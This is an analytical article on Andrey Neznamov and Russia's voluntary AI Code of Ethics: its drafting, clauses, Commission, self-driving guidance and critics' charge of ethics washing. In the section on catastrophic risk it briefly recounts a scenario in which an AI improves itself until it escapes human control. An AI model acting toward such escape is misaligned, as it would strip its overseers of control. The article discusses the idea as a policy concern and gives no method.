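# Andrey Neznamov and Russia's Code of Ethics in AI

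## Who is Andrey Neznamov, and how did Russia's AI ethics code come about?

Andrey Neznamov is a Russian legal scholar and a manager at Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Before joining the bank, he worked at an international law firm and wrote draft rules for robots. He chairs the commission that carries out Russia's Code of Ethics in AI, which is voluntary and covers civilian artificial intelligence. The Code came from the AI Alliance, a Russian industry association to which Sberbank belongs. A first group of companies, universities and research institutes signed it in October 2021.

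The Code is soft law, meaning rules that guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce. In *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues (2021) list principles, guidelines, certification, standards and codes among the forms of soft law. They argue for it on the grounds that a fast-moving technology soon exposes gaps in existing rules, while legislators may hold the technology back if they rush out new rules before studying it. They cite a survey by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, who found 634 soft-law programmes for AI over two decades, about 90% of them from 2016 to 2019. Only about 4% were professional guidelines and codes of conduct, so Russia came to soft law on AI fairly late and chose one of its rarer forms. Anna Abramova, the paper's lead author, runs the AI centre at MGIMO, a Moscow university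 that signed the Code. She later joined the commission that Neznamov chairs.

### From robot law to Sberbank

By 2017 Neznamov had a candidate of legal sciences degree, roughly a PhD, and worked at the law firm Dentons. Early that year he and a Dentons colleague, Viktor Naumov, started Robopravo, a non-profit research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI, which Neznamov headed. The account of its founding comes from the business outlet RBC, whose article the centre reprinted in its November digest, *Информационный бюллетень новостей и публикаций о регулировании робототехники и искусственного интеллекта* (2017).

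In December 2016 the newspaper Vedomosti reported that Naumov and the investor Dmitry Grishin had drafted a robotics law, which would have added a chapter on autonomous robots to Russia's Civil Code. *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context* (Arkhipov and Naumov, 2017) discusses the development of that first Russian bill. A Robopravo representative told RBC that Grishin's proposal had prompted a broader effort, and in November 2017 Neznamov and Naumov published a Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. Its rules would require robots to keep a "black box" record of their actions, and would require those working among people without direct human control to have an emergency "red button".

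In an interview with Realnoe Vremya, *We must not allow to destroy mankind*, Neznamov said the convention mostly gathered rules that others had already proposed, from Isaac Asimov to members of the European Parliament, with some additions. Robopravo sent it to the State Duma (the lower house of parliament), the Foreign Ministry and Russia's representative at the UN. The convention's rules were meant for funders, owners, operators, users and public authorities as well as developers, and the Code later addressed a similarly broad group.

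In November 2020, Neznamov was executive director of Sberbank's Center for Data Research for State Bodies, according to ICT.Moscow's *Andrey Neznamov has been appointed chairman of the international group* (2020), a short notice about a Council of Europe appointment. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, an undated page on the Alliance's website, gives his next known titles as managing director of Sberbank's AI Regulation Center and head of the Alliance's "Normative Regulation" working group. The page dates from late 2022 at the earliest, because its newest event, a signing at the Eastern Economic Forum, is listed above one at a 2022 trade fair. The timing matters for the question of who wrote the Code.

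Neznamov was still a managing director of Sberbank in October 2025, according to the author note in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025), whose other two authors also work at the bank. The most recent evidence comes from the Russian Orthodox Church's commission on bioethics and high technology, whose secretary met Sberbank's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, on 28 November 2026. The commission's account of the meeting, published in Радонеж's *Представители Сбербанка и Синодальной комиссии по биоэтике и высоким технологиям обсудили моральные* (2026), lists Neznamov among those present as managing director of Sberbank's Centre for Human-Centred AI and chair of the Code's commission. An undated membership list, AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Advisory Council*, gives his title as the centre's "director". The two sources agree on the important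 points, and the difference in title may be one of translation or grade.

### The bank and the Alliance

Sberbank, in which the Russian state holds a controlling stake, is one of the country's main AI developers. In *Customer-oriented approach vital in AI-driven economy, says Sberbank CFO* (Chugueva and Zhang, 2026), the bank's chief financial officer, Taras Skvortsov, says it spent about 100 billion rubles ($1.15 billion) on AI research and development in 2024. It planned to invest 350 billion rubles by 2026, with a focus on its own model, GigaChat.

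Sberbank also drafts state policy. CNA, a US research organisation, followed one such case in *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020). Sberbank wrote the first version of the federal project on AI, with a budget of 120 billion rubles. In December 2020 the government approved a 36.3 billion ruble version for 2021 to 2024, which Sberbank's AI competence centre had also prepared. One of its minor items was a public discussion to identify the main issues in AI ethics. So when work on an ethics code began, a company with a large financial stake in AI was already drafting the government's plans for it.

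Six organizations founded the AI Alliance in November 2019: Sberbank, the search company Yandex, the internet group Mail.ru (now VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund. All of them develop, buy or invest in AI, so the Alliance wrote rules for its own members when it wrote the Code.

### Two state documents and a presidential request

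The national AI strategy, which the President of the Russian Federation (2019) approved by decree on 10 October 2019, provided the framework for the ethics code. It contains few directly binding rules. *Правовые аспекты реализации Национальной стратегии развития искусственного интеллекта до 2030 года* (2019), a law-journal article published that December, sorts the world's AI strategies into three models and places Russia's in the one that relies mainly on planning documents and gives minimal weight to directly applicable norms.

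On 9 November, a month after the decree, Vladimir Putin spoke at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference. He suggested that "the professional community and companies" think about drawing up moral rules for dealings between humans and AI, as reported in TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. This was a year before the request that officials later cited as the Code's origin.

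The idea of an industry ethics code entered government policy in August 2020 with Правительство РФ's *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники* (2020), a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024. In it, the government acknowledged that Russia had no legislation specific to AI and that public distrust was one of the main obstacles to wider use. It proposed light regulation, with the main aim of stimulating the technology. Using AI would not in itself be a reason to restrict a system, and restrictive rules would be limited to cases of objectively high risk. The concept's principles also include more self-regulation by the market and the writing of ethical codes. The President asked for an industry code four months later.

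ICT.Moscow calls Neznamov a co-author of both the strategy and the concept. The notice is weak evidence by itself, since it is only a few sentences long, carries a Sberbank tag, and does not specify what he contributed to either. The concept's similarity to the 2017 convention offers some support for his role in that document. Article 7 of the convention bars the creation of robots able to harm a person purposefully and on their own initiative, and the concept has a general rule restricting AI systems able to do the same, in very nearly the same Russian words. Article 20 places human safety above every other goal in building robots, and the concept does likewise for human well-being and safety. Both texts may draw on the same earlier rules, since the convention was itself a collection of other people's rules, but the overlap is what one would expect if ICT.Moscow is right.

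Putin returned to the subject at AI Journey on 4 December 2020. He said that people should think through the risks of AI beforehand, according to TASS's *Putin calls for analysis of all AI-related risks*, and CNA reported that he also said it was important to create a "moral-ethical code". Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko later described this as the President entrusting the AI community with an internal code of its own. According to an official statement that MGIMO published, work on the code was beginning "on behalf of the President" and would rely on the professional community. The Alliance called the result "self-regulation", but the industry wrote the code at the President's request.

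### Sberbank's own principles

Sberbank wrote rules for itself first. On 2 March 2021, the Armenian financial site Banks.am reported in *Sber becomes one of Russia's first business groups to set AI ethics* that the bank's board had approved five principles, which required AI in the group to be secure, explainable, reliable, responsible and fair. The full text, in EWDN's *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles*, is short and general. For example, the bank "strives to ensure maximum transparency" and promises to use AI "fairly, objectively, and on equal terms". A working group under the bank's environmental, social and governance committee was to settle disputed cases, examine risks when a unit asked, and monitor how well the principles were adopted.

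These principles bind every company in the Sberbank group, which makes them stricter in form than the national Code, since a parent company can give its subsidiaries orders. Herman Gref, the chief executive, said that companies outside the group did not have to use them. Seven months later Sberbank was among the first to sign a code meant for the whole market. There is little evidence that the five principles were a first draft of that code, or that Neznamov was the link between the two. Neither Banks.am nor EWDN mentions him, and a shared employer is weak evidence of a connection.

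### Drafting and signing

AI Alliance Russia drew up the Code during 2021 with the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development, according to HSE University in Moscow, whose experts took part. The drafters then took the text to the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, and to the Civic Chamber, a state consultative body, for what the Alliance called the final rounds of public discussion.

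According to HSE's account of Chernyshenko's speech at the signing, about 500 experts helped develop the Code. The account includes no list of names or definition of what counted as taking part. The figure could include people who only sat through a hearing, so it is a better indication of how widely the drafters consulted than of how many people wrote the text.

The signing took place in late October 2021 at a Moscow forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: the Beginning of Trust". HSE names seventeen signatories, itself included:

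- the companies Sberbank, Yandex, VK, MTS, Gazprom Neft, Rostelecom, Rosatom and the property site CIAN;
- the universities HSE, ITMO, MGIMO, MIPT and Innopolis;
- the Kurchatov Institute, the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Sirius educational centre and the Skolkovo Foundation.

*Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021), by the software association RUSSOFT, also lists the Russian Direct Investment Fund and the technical university Skoltech among the first signatories, so all six founders of the Alliance signed at the start. RUSSOFT reported that at least a hundred Russian AI companies were expected to join by the end of the year. After eight more organisations signed at the next AI Journey, the Alliance put the total at about 30.

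According to the opening of AI Alliance Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021), the document they signed is a set of recommendations for matters that Russian law and technical regulation do not yet cover. Among the officials at the forum, Tatyana Matveeva, who headed the presidential office for communications technology, expected the Code to help Russian developers win acceptance in foreign markets. Ruslan Ibragimov, director of legal research at HSE, thought its provisions would be incorporated into technical standards and then into law.

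Ibragimov is also the only person HSE names as having taken part in the drafting discussions. He and Neznamov had belonged to the same small circle for years. In 2017, when Ibragimov was a vice-president of MTS, Robopravo's digest reprinted an article in which he and Taisiya Chirkova proposed principles for programs and robots, including human control and transparency.

Neznamov's own part is less clear. HSE and RUSSOFT both credit institutions, and neither names him; the Sberbank executive on HSE's list of forum speakers is Vedyakhin. The evidence connecting Neznamov to the text is his title, head of the working group on regulation in the association that produced it. A person in that post would very likely have helped draft the code, and may well have led the drafting. But the Alliance page with that title dates from about a year after the signing and doesn't specify who wrote what. His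 role is documented from 2022, when the signatories' representatives elected him to chair their new commission.

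## What does the Code ask of its signatories, and how does the Commission work?

The Code is a stopgap by design. It covers only civilian uses of AI that the law does not regulate, so a use drops out of its scope once parliament legislates on it. The Code addresses "AI Actors", which AI Alliance Russia's English text defines as anyone who takes part in the life cycle of an AI system. That includes developers, data providers, manufacturers, operators and customers, as well as the officials who write rules and standards. Foreign companies count if their systems operate in Russia or affect people there.

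### Six groups of principles

The first half of the Code sorts its principles into six groups:

- Human rights and interests come first. This group covers human autonomy, compliance with the law, non-discrimination and risk assessment.
- People who create and use AI should do so responsibly. Here the Code deals with precaution, harm, disclosure to users, security, voluntary certification and "strong" AI.
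- Humans always answer for the consequences of using AI, and should supervise it.
- AI belongs where it benefits people, and users of a system must keep to its stated purpose.
- Developing AI matters more than competing over it. Developers should compare systems honestly, warn each other of critical vulnerabilities and share data.
- Information about what AI can do, and about its risks, should be truthful.

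Some of the Code is closer to industrial policy than to ethics. Under clause 5.3, for example, signatories should help create conditions that attract private investment in AI. Other parts had precedents. Clause 2.4 rules out any system capable of purposefully harming people, and both Neznamov's 2017 convention and the government's 2020 concept had a similar rule.

Because no court enforces the Code, its choice of verbs matters. In the English version, "must" mostly applies to duties that signatories already have, such as obeying Russian law (1.3) and following the legislation on personal data (2.6), though exceptions include the rule on stated purpose (4.1). Much of the moral content uses "should". Several clauses that would require real money or effort from a company use "are encouraged to", including those on assessing risks, building tools that detect discrimination, and telling users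 that they are dealing with AI. The Code encourages outside risk assessment only in special cases, for critical applications, and only where it would not harm the system's performance or security and would protect the developer's trade secrets.

### Four clauses in detail

Under clause 3.2, signatories should not give an AI system the right to make a responsible moral choice, or shift responsibility for the consequences of its decisions onto it. A person must always answer for those consequences. Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko cited this rule in a lecture at a youth festival in September 2026, according to RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026). But "person" here includes a legal entity, so a company can be the responsible party without any individual having to answer. The Code leaves open which company that is, and only encourages participants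 to work out who is responsible at each stage. If a hospital misreads a scan with the help of software it bought, clause 3.2 rules out blaming the software but does not settle how the hospital and the developer should divide the blame.

Clause 2.5 encourages signatories to tell users when they are dealing with AI, if this affects their rights or critical areas of their lives, and to let them end the interaction. The AI Alliance's *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024), a book that Neznamov edited, repeats this advice but adds exceptions. Some are easy to accept, such as not requiring a notice that a navigation app uses AI. The exception for urgent services is harder to defend. The book gives medical appointments as an example, where emphasising the use of AI may be undesirable because users may distrust the system and lose the benefit. But health is surely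 a critical area of life, and a patient's likely distrust is a reason to inform them. The book is firmer that a system should answer honestly when a user asks whether it is AI.

Clause 1.4, on discrimination, has a wide exemption. Signatories should check that their algorithms and data do not discriminate intentionally, on grounds that include race, political views, religion, age and social status. A sentence in brackets exempts rules that a company openly declares for user groups segmented by such factors. On a plain reading, a lender that announces different terms for different age groups is not discriminating under the Code, even if it gives no justification. Russian law may still forbid what the Code permits. The word "intentionally" leaves another gap, because much of the bias in machine learning comes unintentionally from skewed data.

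Clause 2.9 has the most ambitious heading in the document, on controlling recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The text under the heading doesn't address that subject. It encourages signatories to cooperate in identifying ways of creating universal or "strong" AI ("general" in the international version) and in preventing the threats it may carry. Neither version defines the term, sets a capability threshold or specifies a test for developers to run. The clause also places the use of such AI under state control. Since that control applies to use, it is unclear whether a company could train such a system without any official involvement.

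### Joining the Code

An organisation joins by sending a written application to the AI Alliance, by filling in an online form or by signing through a state electronic service. Under the Commission's statute, it becomes a signatory when the Commission approves its application. The Alliance, which acts as the secretariat, then has one working day to publish the new signatory's details in an open register. The Commission may set an application aside for further discussion, but the process doesn't include any inspection of the applicant's AI systems.

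Each signatory appoints an AI ethics officer, preferably on joining and otherwise within two months. Officers put the Code into practice inside their organisations, represent them at meetings and give the Commission information, unless doing so would breach confidentiality. If an officer misses more than two meetings, or repeatedly fails to provide information without good reason, the secretariat can request a replacement.

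Companies may also have a financial reason to sign. The Code allows decisions on "support measures" to take into account whether an organisation has joined and follows it, though it names no particular programme. Since nobody inspects applicants, a signature alone would be poor evidence of how a company behaves.

### The Commission's powers

The ethics officers meet at least once a year. They approve the statute and elect the Commission and its chair, who serve two-year terms with no limit on re-election. The Commission must have an odd number of members, at least seven, with a balance between companies and scientific or public organisations. It meets at least quarterly and decides by simple majority. The chair sets the agenda, signs documents and approves each decision after the vote. The statute doesn't say what happens if the chair withholds approval, so the chair may in effect have a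 veto.

The Commission can request information from signatories. It must also submit an annual report on implementation to a Supervisory Board, which coordinates state bodies, business, developers and religious denominations. If a signatory breaks the Code, the Commission's only real sanction is to propose that the Board remove it from the register. The Commission cannot impose fines. The statute contains no procedure for investigating complaints and no requirement to publish the outcome.

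The Commission's remit excludes state bodies, so it does not consider how ministries, parliament, the courts, regulators or the Bank of Russia apply the Code. Yet the Code defines officials who write AI rules as AI Actors. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), a promotional account published before a signing ceremony, reports that federal and regional government bodies have signed the Code. This exclusion matters most for clause 2.9, where the main safeguard is state control, because the Commission cannot check whether the state exercises that control.

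### Who has sat on the Commission

Neznamov has chaired the Commission from the start. The officers and signatories founded it on 30 May 2022 and elected nine members alongside him, according to the AI Alliance's *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia*. Seven of the nine came from universities, foundations and a research centre, and the other two came from Yandex and MTS. Every company with a seat, including Neznamov's employer, was a founder of the Alliance.

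Three working groups began at the same time, on risk assessment, best practices and criteria for judging compliance. Neznamov said then that Russia had developed "not only the Code, but also the tools to monitor compliance with it". This was premature, because the group that was to write the criteria had only just started.

The officers re-elected him in a vote whose results came out on 26 July 2024. The AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission for the Implementation of the AI* (2024) lists a broader membership, with people from medical technology, law and online video. One member, Vladislav Arkhipov, had written about Russia's first robotics bill with Naumov, Neznamov's partner in Robopravo. Neither election notice gives vote totals or names a rival candidate.

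That term should have ended in July 2026. Neznamov was still chair on 28 November 2026, when he attended the meeting with the Church's bioethics commission that Радонеж reported. There seems to be no public notice of a 2026 election. Either the officers re-elected him without publicity or he has stayed on past his term, which the statute does not cover.

### Declarations, guidance and the White Paper

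At the 2024 meeting, Neznamov summed up the Commission's first two years by listing only signatures and texts: more than 20 signing rounds, over 380 participants, two declarations, several recommendations and a draft White Paper.

The two declarations, which the Alliance credits to "market leaders", cover responsible generative AI and responsible export of AI technology. A third, on general-purpose robots, had followed by 2025. These companies also have a commercial interest in exports, and the Commission's website carries news of Alliance members pushing to make exporting easier. By April 2026 the site listed seven working groups, the newer ones covering medicine, education, justice and journalism. The Commission has issued guidance on recommender systems, on the transparency of algorithms and on digital imitations of people, and the Alliance presented a separate ethics code for healthcare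 in April 2025.

The April 2024 guidance on digital imitations is more concrete than most of the Code. A living person should explicitly consent to the purpose, audience and conditions of use. Viewers should see a label for as long as the imitation is shown. For a dead person, the relatives' consent is enough, and family or friends may use an imitation privately even if the deceased never agreed to one. Commission members were less sure about the psychological risk to mourners. In a vote, 43% favoured bringing in psychologists. The White Paper calls this a majority, though it can only have been the largest share.

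The White Paper covers 42 questions, from whether judges may use AI to whether an algorithm should apologise in public. For each question, it typically gives a short answer, then recommendations, supporting research, cases and expert comments. Neznamov was editor-in-chief, Alexander Krainov of Yandex was scientific editor, and the two other editors worked at Neznamov's centre in Sberbank. The AI Alliance lists 32 contributors, five of them Sberbank staff. Global Digital Forum says more than 90 experts were involved, but that figure may include people the book only quotes, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose comment comes from an appearance at Davos.

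The answers vary in quality. On "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can readily explain, the book asserts that people can understand only primitive AI systems, which "do not work well". It recommends that developers disclose facts such as the training objective and the performance metrics. It advises users to read scientific articles and take courses, which would take a lot of effort for someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan.

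### From clause to advice: the self-driving car

The guidance on self-driving vehicles shows how the Commission turns a principle into a recommendation. It deals with the trolley problem, a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for several people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill only one. With a self-driving car, the developer would have to make that choice in advance.

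Krainov and Elena Suragina of MTS led the group that wrote the first version, according to the AI Alliance's *The Trolley Problem* (2023). That draft, *Проблема вагонетки* (2023), came out in September with three recommendations. In an emergency, a system should put avoiding harm to people above avoiding any other loss. If deaths are unavoidable, it should try to minimise their number and the severity of the harm. It should not rank one person above another. Of the signatories who voted, 62% wanted to adopt the draft as it stood and 35% wanted changes or more work. The draft still went back for further research, and the announcement does not explain why.

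The December version, *Подходы к проблеме вагонетки в разрезе беспилотного наземного транспорта* (2023), draws on interviews with Russian and foreign developers and on published research. It starts from the conclusions that all lives have equal value and that, in practice, nobody who programs a self-driving vehicle has to decide whose life is worth more. None of its five principles refers to a clause of the Code, but each has a fairly close counterpart there.

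| Nearest clause of the Code | Principle in the guidance | Advice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4, no harm | Human life is the highest value | Avoid endangering people, whatever else is lost |
| 3.2, responsibility | Ethical neutrality | Build in no ethical choice about whom to harm |
| 1.4, non-discrimination | No social distinctions | Do not select people by age, sex, race or status |
| 1.3, compliance with the law | Follow traffic rules | Break them only when necessary to avoid a collision |
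| 2.3, precautions | Avoid emergencies | Set limits for speed, grip, visibility and distance |

The new text drops the September recommendation on minimising deaths. It advises developers not to give a system the right to make an ethical assessment of risks or to choose actions that minimise the consequences. This wording closely matches a comment in the same document from SberAutoTech, Sberbank's self-driving company, which thought it premature to trust algorithms with such decisions. SberAutoTech was referring to current technology, whereas the guidance states a general principle. Other developers quoted in the document tended towards the opposite view. The truck maker KamAZ thought a system should do everything it can to soften an unavoidable collision, and Ivan Deylid of Innopolis University favoured calculating which manoeuvre was most likely to end safely.

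The White Paper returned to the question a year later and handled it worse. Its short answer is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic rules and "the principle of causing the least harm". A few lines later, it bars developers from programming the car to choose between options to minimise the consequences. Suppose a car cannot stop in time and can either carry on towards five people or swerve towards one. The least-harm principle favours swerving, but this neutrality rules out comparing the two outcomes. Carrying on would also result from a programmer's decision, so neutrality does not remove the moral choice from the design.

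The guidance probably changed little in practice. The Chinese company Baidu told the Commission that its detection software already made no distinction by age or demographic group. Dmitry Kulikov of Evocargo, a maker of driverless trucks, said that an autopilot usually tries to brake first and does not choose whom to hit. The one piece of engineering advice, on operating limits, includes no numbers that an outsider could use to check a vehicle.

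### Evidence of compliance

Before the Code, only three Russian companies had rules of this kind, Sberbank and Yandex among them, according to Kommersant (2021). By April 2026 the register had 1,294 signatories, each of which is supposed to have an ethics officer. Many more organisations have now made a formal commitment to AI ethics, but the Commission's published summaries contain no figures on whether they build or use AI any differently. Neznamov's 2024 review, the Global Digital Forum account and the Commission's website do not mention any product that a signatory altered or withdrew because of the Code, or any signatory that the Commission removed for breaking it.

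No breach has been reported among more than a thousand organisations, more likely because nobody is looking very hard than because those involved are reluctant to publicise their conduct. The Commission did publicise good conduct, with AI ethics awards at its forums in 2023 and 2024. The Code may still have had some effect, since officers may have stopped bad projects quietly and companies rarely advertise such things. The working group that assesses whether signatories comply has six listed members, including Neznamov, whose own employer is a signatory.

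Members of the public can report unethical uses of AI through a form on the website, and the Commission promises to reply. It also publishes answers to the most important and frequent questions. The two answers posted in April 2026 were about disclosure and about the reliability of generative AI, and neither mentioned a complaint against a company.

Such documents have critics inside Russia too. In a June 2024 seminar notice, the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow described a large share of AI ethics recommendations and regulations as nothing more than wishes, and complained that few serious studies dealt with what real systems can do. The notice did not name the Code, but the criticism fits the Code's general clauses better than the self-driving guidance, for which the Commission at least consulted engineers. The annual report to the Supervisory Board would be the natural place to show that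 the Code has had some effect, but the statute does not require anyone to publish it.

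## What has Neznamov argued about AI law, soft law and risk?

The 2017 Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, Neznamov's earliest major text on AI and his strictest, said developers should presume that AI was dangerous. By 2025 he was defending a looser mix of statutes, ethical codes and technical standards.

### The 2017 convention

His authorship of the convention is much clearer than his part in the Code. The title page in Robopravo's digest lists only Neznamov and Naumov. The Russian International Affairs Council (2019), a think tank that hosted a debate on the text, names the same two authors, as does a Dentons press release that Miriam McNabb summarised for the drone news site DroneLife.

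Several of the 42 articles go well beyond the later Code. Under Article 31, researchers, developers and funders must treat any AI technology as dangerous to people until someone proves otherwise. Article 30 forbids them to dismiss the view that AI may carry existential risks. Under Article 9, robots at work should not expose anyone to a greater risk to life or health than the same process would involve without them. The convention also covers military robots, which the Code leaves out.

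Article 31 puts the burden of proof on the developer but specifies no safety test and no body to judge the proof. Read literally, it applies equally to a spam filter and a system that runs a power station. Under the government's 2020 concept, which ICT.Moscow says Neznamov co-wrote, using AI is not in itself a reason for restrictions, which is nearly the opposite position. The Code, which mostly encourages developers to assess risks, is closer to the concept than to the convention.

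One idea that did survive is the voluntary declaration, which the Code also relies on. Article 38 lets anyone declare that they will follow the convention voluntarily, in whole or in part, until it becomes binding.

At the council's debate in May 2019, Ilya Rogachev of the Foreign Ministry warned that states might find it hard to agree on universal rules in areas close to their national interests. Participants also worried that the convention left the definition of "robot" to each country's usage or, failing that, to an international standard. Elena Seredkina, a philosopher from Perm, pointed out that German lawmakers deal with technologies such as driverless vehicles and robot nurses one at a time. Neznamov later defended a similar approach for Russia. His 2025 article describes the convention as an attempt to stir up discussion and credits it to the research centre, without mentioning that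 he co-wrote it.

### Catastrophic risk, jobs and generative AI

Neznamov discussed AI catastrophe most fully in his late 2017 interview with Realnoe Vremya, where he described two ways it could happen. In the first, a system that controls a country's power grid fails without having any hostile goal. In the second, which he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer James Barrat, an AI keeps building better copies of itself until it is far more intelligent than people and escapes their control.

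He attributed these fears to other experts, but said that lawyers must intervene if there is even a 0.000001% chance that "strong AI" will destroy humanity. With a world population of eight billion, that chance of one in a hundred million works out at about 80 expected deaths. Many everyday hazards cause more, so the same threshold would justify legal action against almost any technology. One could defend a threshold that low by also counting the future generations that extinction would prevent, but Neznamov did not make that argument. He probably meant the figure as emphasis. He also said that laws must not hold technology back, and he did not explain which aim should take priority when the two conflict.

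When asked how far behind Russia was in AI, Neznamov replied that very few people can judge how advanced any country is, because states and large corporations do not always develop AI openly. This secrecy is also a problem for voluntary codes, since a developer that hides a project is unlikely to submit it to an ethics commission.

The interviewer asked Neznamov whether new technology makes people stupider, takes away their work and leaves them less happy. He answered that the lives robots could save, for example by reducing road deaths, clearly outweighed "abstract questions of happiness or unhappiness", and he called robots "an absolute boon" for the time being. He did not discuss employment, although losing a job is hardly an abstract question.

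His later public comments on these subjects are sparse. A RIA Mediabank photo caption lists him as taking part in a debate called "AI: A Competitor or an Ally?" but does not include anything he said. The 2025 article describes generative AI as carrying significant risk despite its benefits, and notes growing interest in labelling AI-made content so that people can trace its origin. It does not discuss extinction, loss of control or unemployment.

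The evidence is too thin to conclude that Neznamov stopped worrying about catastrophe once he worked for a bank that builds AI, because the 2025 article surveys Russian regulation, which barely covers the subject. Still, he chairs the body responsible for clause 2.9, the Code's vague provision on "strong" AI, and he seems to have published no account of how the clause should work.

Sergei Markov, who developed Sberbank's GigaChat model, holds a very different view from the one Neznamov expressed in 2017. According to an editorial in Nezavisimaya gazeta (2024), Markov thinks attempts to restrict AI could be significantly riskier than the emergence of a dangerous superintelligence.

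### Ethics for people, and a claim to leadership

The AI Alliance reported that when Neznamov took the chair in May 2022, he said Russia had become "one of the leaders" in soft law. He offered no ranking or comparison with other countries, and Russia had adopted soft law fairly late. A better argument would have been that the Code came with a public register, an ethics officer for each signatory and a standing commission.

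Neznamov also presents AI ethics as being about how people apply the technology, not the ethics of computers or algorithms. This fits the Code, under which a person or company must always be responsible for what a system does. The earlier convention, by contrast, placed duties on "intelligent robots" themselves in Article 8, much as Asimov's laws did. Article 29 allowed robots to act as legal persons and own other robots where national law permitted it.

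The newer view is more practical because a commission can communicate with companies but not with robots. It works less well when a system behaves in a way neither its developer nor its user intended. Someone then has to ask how the machine makes its choices and which choices it ought to make. The Commission's guidance on self-driving cars is largely about those questions, so in practice it is hard to separate the ethics of people from the ethics of machines.

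### The case for hybrid regulation

Neznamov made his most developed argument about AI law in a 2025 article with two Sberbank colleagues, Elvira Chache and Daria Churilova. They argue that Russia has chosen a hybrid approach, combining statutes, ethical rules and technical standards, over a single comprehensive law like the European Union's AI Act. They believe this balances innovation against protecting the public. The term "hybrid" was already in official use, since a government session under Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had called for such an approach in September 2023.

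Most of the article lists Russian rules. The best evidence for the hybrid approach comes from regulatory sandboxes, experimental regimes that exempt named participants from certain rules for a trial period. Russia had 16 of them, most in transport and health. In one, Yandex may test cars on public roads in Moscow with a test driver on board, but it may test cars with nobody inside only at the Skolkovo and Innopolis technology centres. Another allows driverless trucks for three years on routes including the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. Since July 2024, the law has required sandbox participants to insure against liability for harm to people or property, and a commission investigates when harm occurs.

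These are specific, binding rules for a technology that people can observe in use, and a general AI act might well have handled driverless trucks worse. But the number of sandboxes mostly measures how often the state has relaxed its rules. The article gives no figures on accidents or complaints, which readers would need to judge whether the trials also protected the public.

The figure for technical standards is weaker evidence. A government programme for 2021 to 2024 provided for 131 AI standards, in fields from education to water transport. The article came out after the programme had ended but doesn't give the number completed. It does mention 12 approved standards for AI in clinical medicine. Certification against the standards is voluntary.

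Neznamov and colleagues also cite surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. The 2021 figure is hard to check because their footnote for that survey gives the address of a different document, a 2024 index of how ready industries are to adopt AI. Even if both figures are right, they measure developers' comfort, which would be just as high if the rules required very little as if they were well designed. A survey of patients, borrowers or passengers would have better tested whether the approach protects the public.

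The article covers the ethical part of the hybrid in one short paragraph on the Code, which describes who drafted it and notes that joining is voluntary. The article does not discuss the Commission's work or how signatories have behaved, which is surprising because its lead author chairs the Commission.

The article's use of the word "horizontal" is also confusing. Lawyers normally use it for rules that apply across all sectors, as the EU's act does, and "vertical" for rules that deal with one sector at a time. Neznamov and colleagues first use it in the normal sense, reporting that the world is cautious about "universal horizontal legislation". Two pages later, they write that Russia did not follow the EU and chose a "horizontal rather than vertical" model. In the normal sense, this would make Russia's approach the same as the EU's, yet most of the rules they then describe are for particular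 fields, such as vehicles, medical software and recommender systems. Perhaps they only mean that Russia's rules, taken together, reach many sectors.

The contrast with Europe is less sharp than the article suggests, because the EU's act also relies on technical standards and codes of practice. The disagreement is over whether a binding general law should sit above those standards and codes. The article says little about what such a law would cost or prevent, so its case against the European model rests mostly on the claim that other countries prefer flexibility.

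### Whom does soft law serve?

The government's 2020 concept expired at the end of 2024. According to the same article, an association of AI companies, apparently the AI Alliance, drafted its replacement. Critics of Russian AI policy worry about this kind of arrangement. *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (Papyshev and Yarime, 2022) drew on 50 interviews with policymakers, AI company representatives and academics in Russia. It found that large technology companies had strongly influenced the country's approach. The companies saw a chance to avoid oversight and worked to remove concrete measures from the policy.

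Papyshev and Yarime call the result a "regulatory gift". The government knowingly chose rules that favoured the industry because it believed the public would gain more from local innovation than from consumer protection. It was also trying to shield Russian technology companies from sanctions. Papyshev and Yarime see a danger of ethics washing, in which companies talk about ethics to avoid real limits.

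Interviews are more useful for learning about motives than for measuring effects. These interview findings agree with the documents, which show that Sberbank drafted the federal AI project and that the Alliance wrote the Code for its own members. Papyshev and Yarime warn that the gift creates an opportunity for ethics washing, which does not mean that any particular signatory has done it.

Defenders of soft law, such as Abramova and colleagues, reply that flexible rules suit an uncertain technology. Papyshev and Yarime themselves accept that this is why many governments avoid strict regulation. A commission can rewrite its guidance in a few months, faster than parliament can correct a statute.

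This is a good argument for rules that are easy to change, but such rules can still be binding. The insurance requirement for sandboxes, for example, protects people during a trial without permanently fixing the technology's rules. Uncertainty can explain why the Code is so general, but not why outsiders cannot check whether signatories follow it.

Neznamov's best answer to Papyshev and Yarime may be that Russia has added binding rules since they published. A 2023 law requires websites to disclose their use of recommender systems and to publish how they work, and the sandbox rules on liability followed a year later. Papyshev and Yarime's description of Russia as governing AI mainly through unenforceable principles was more accurate in 2022 than in 2025. But the improvement came from the statutory part of the hybrid, so it is little evidence that the ethics code works.

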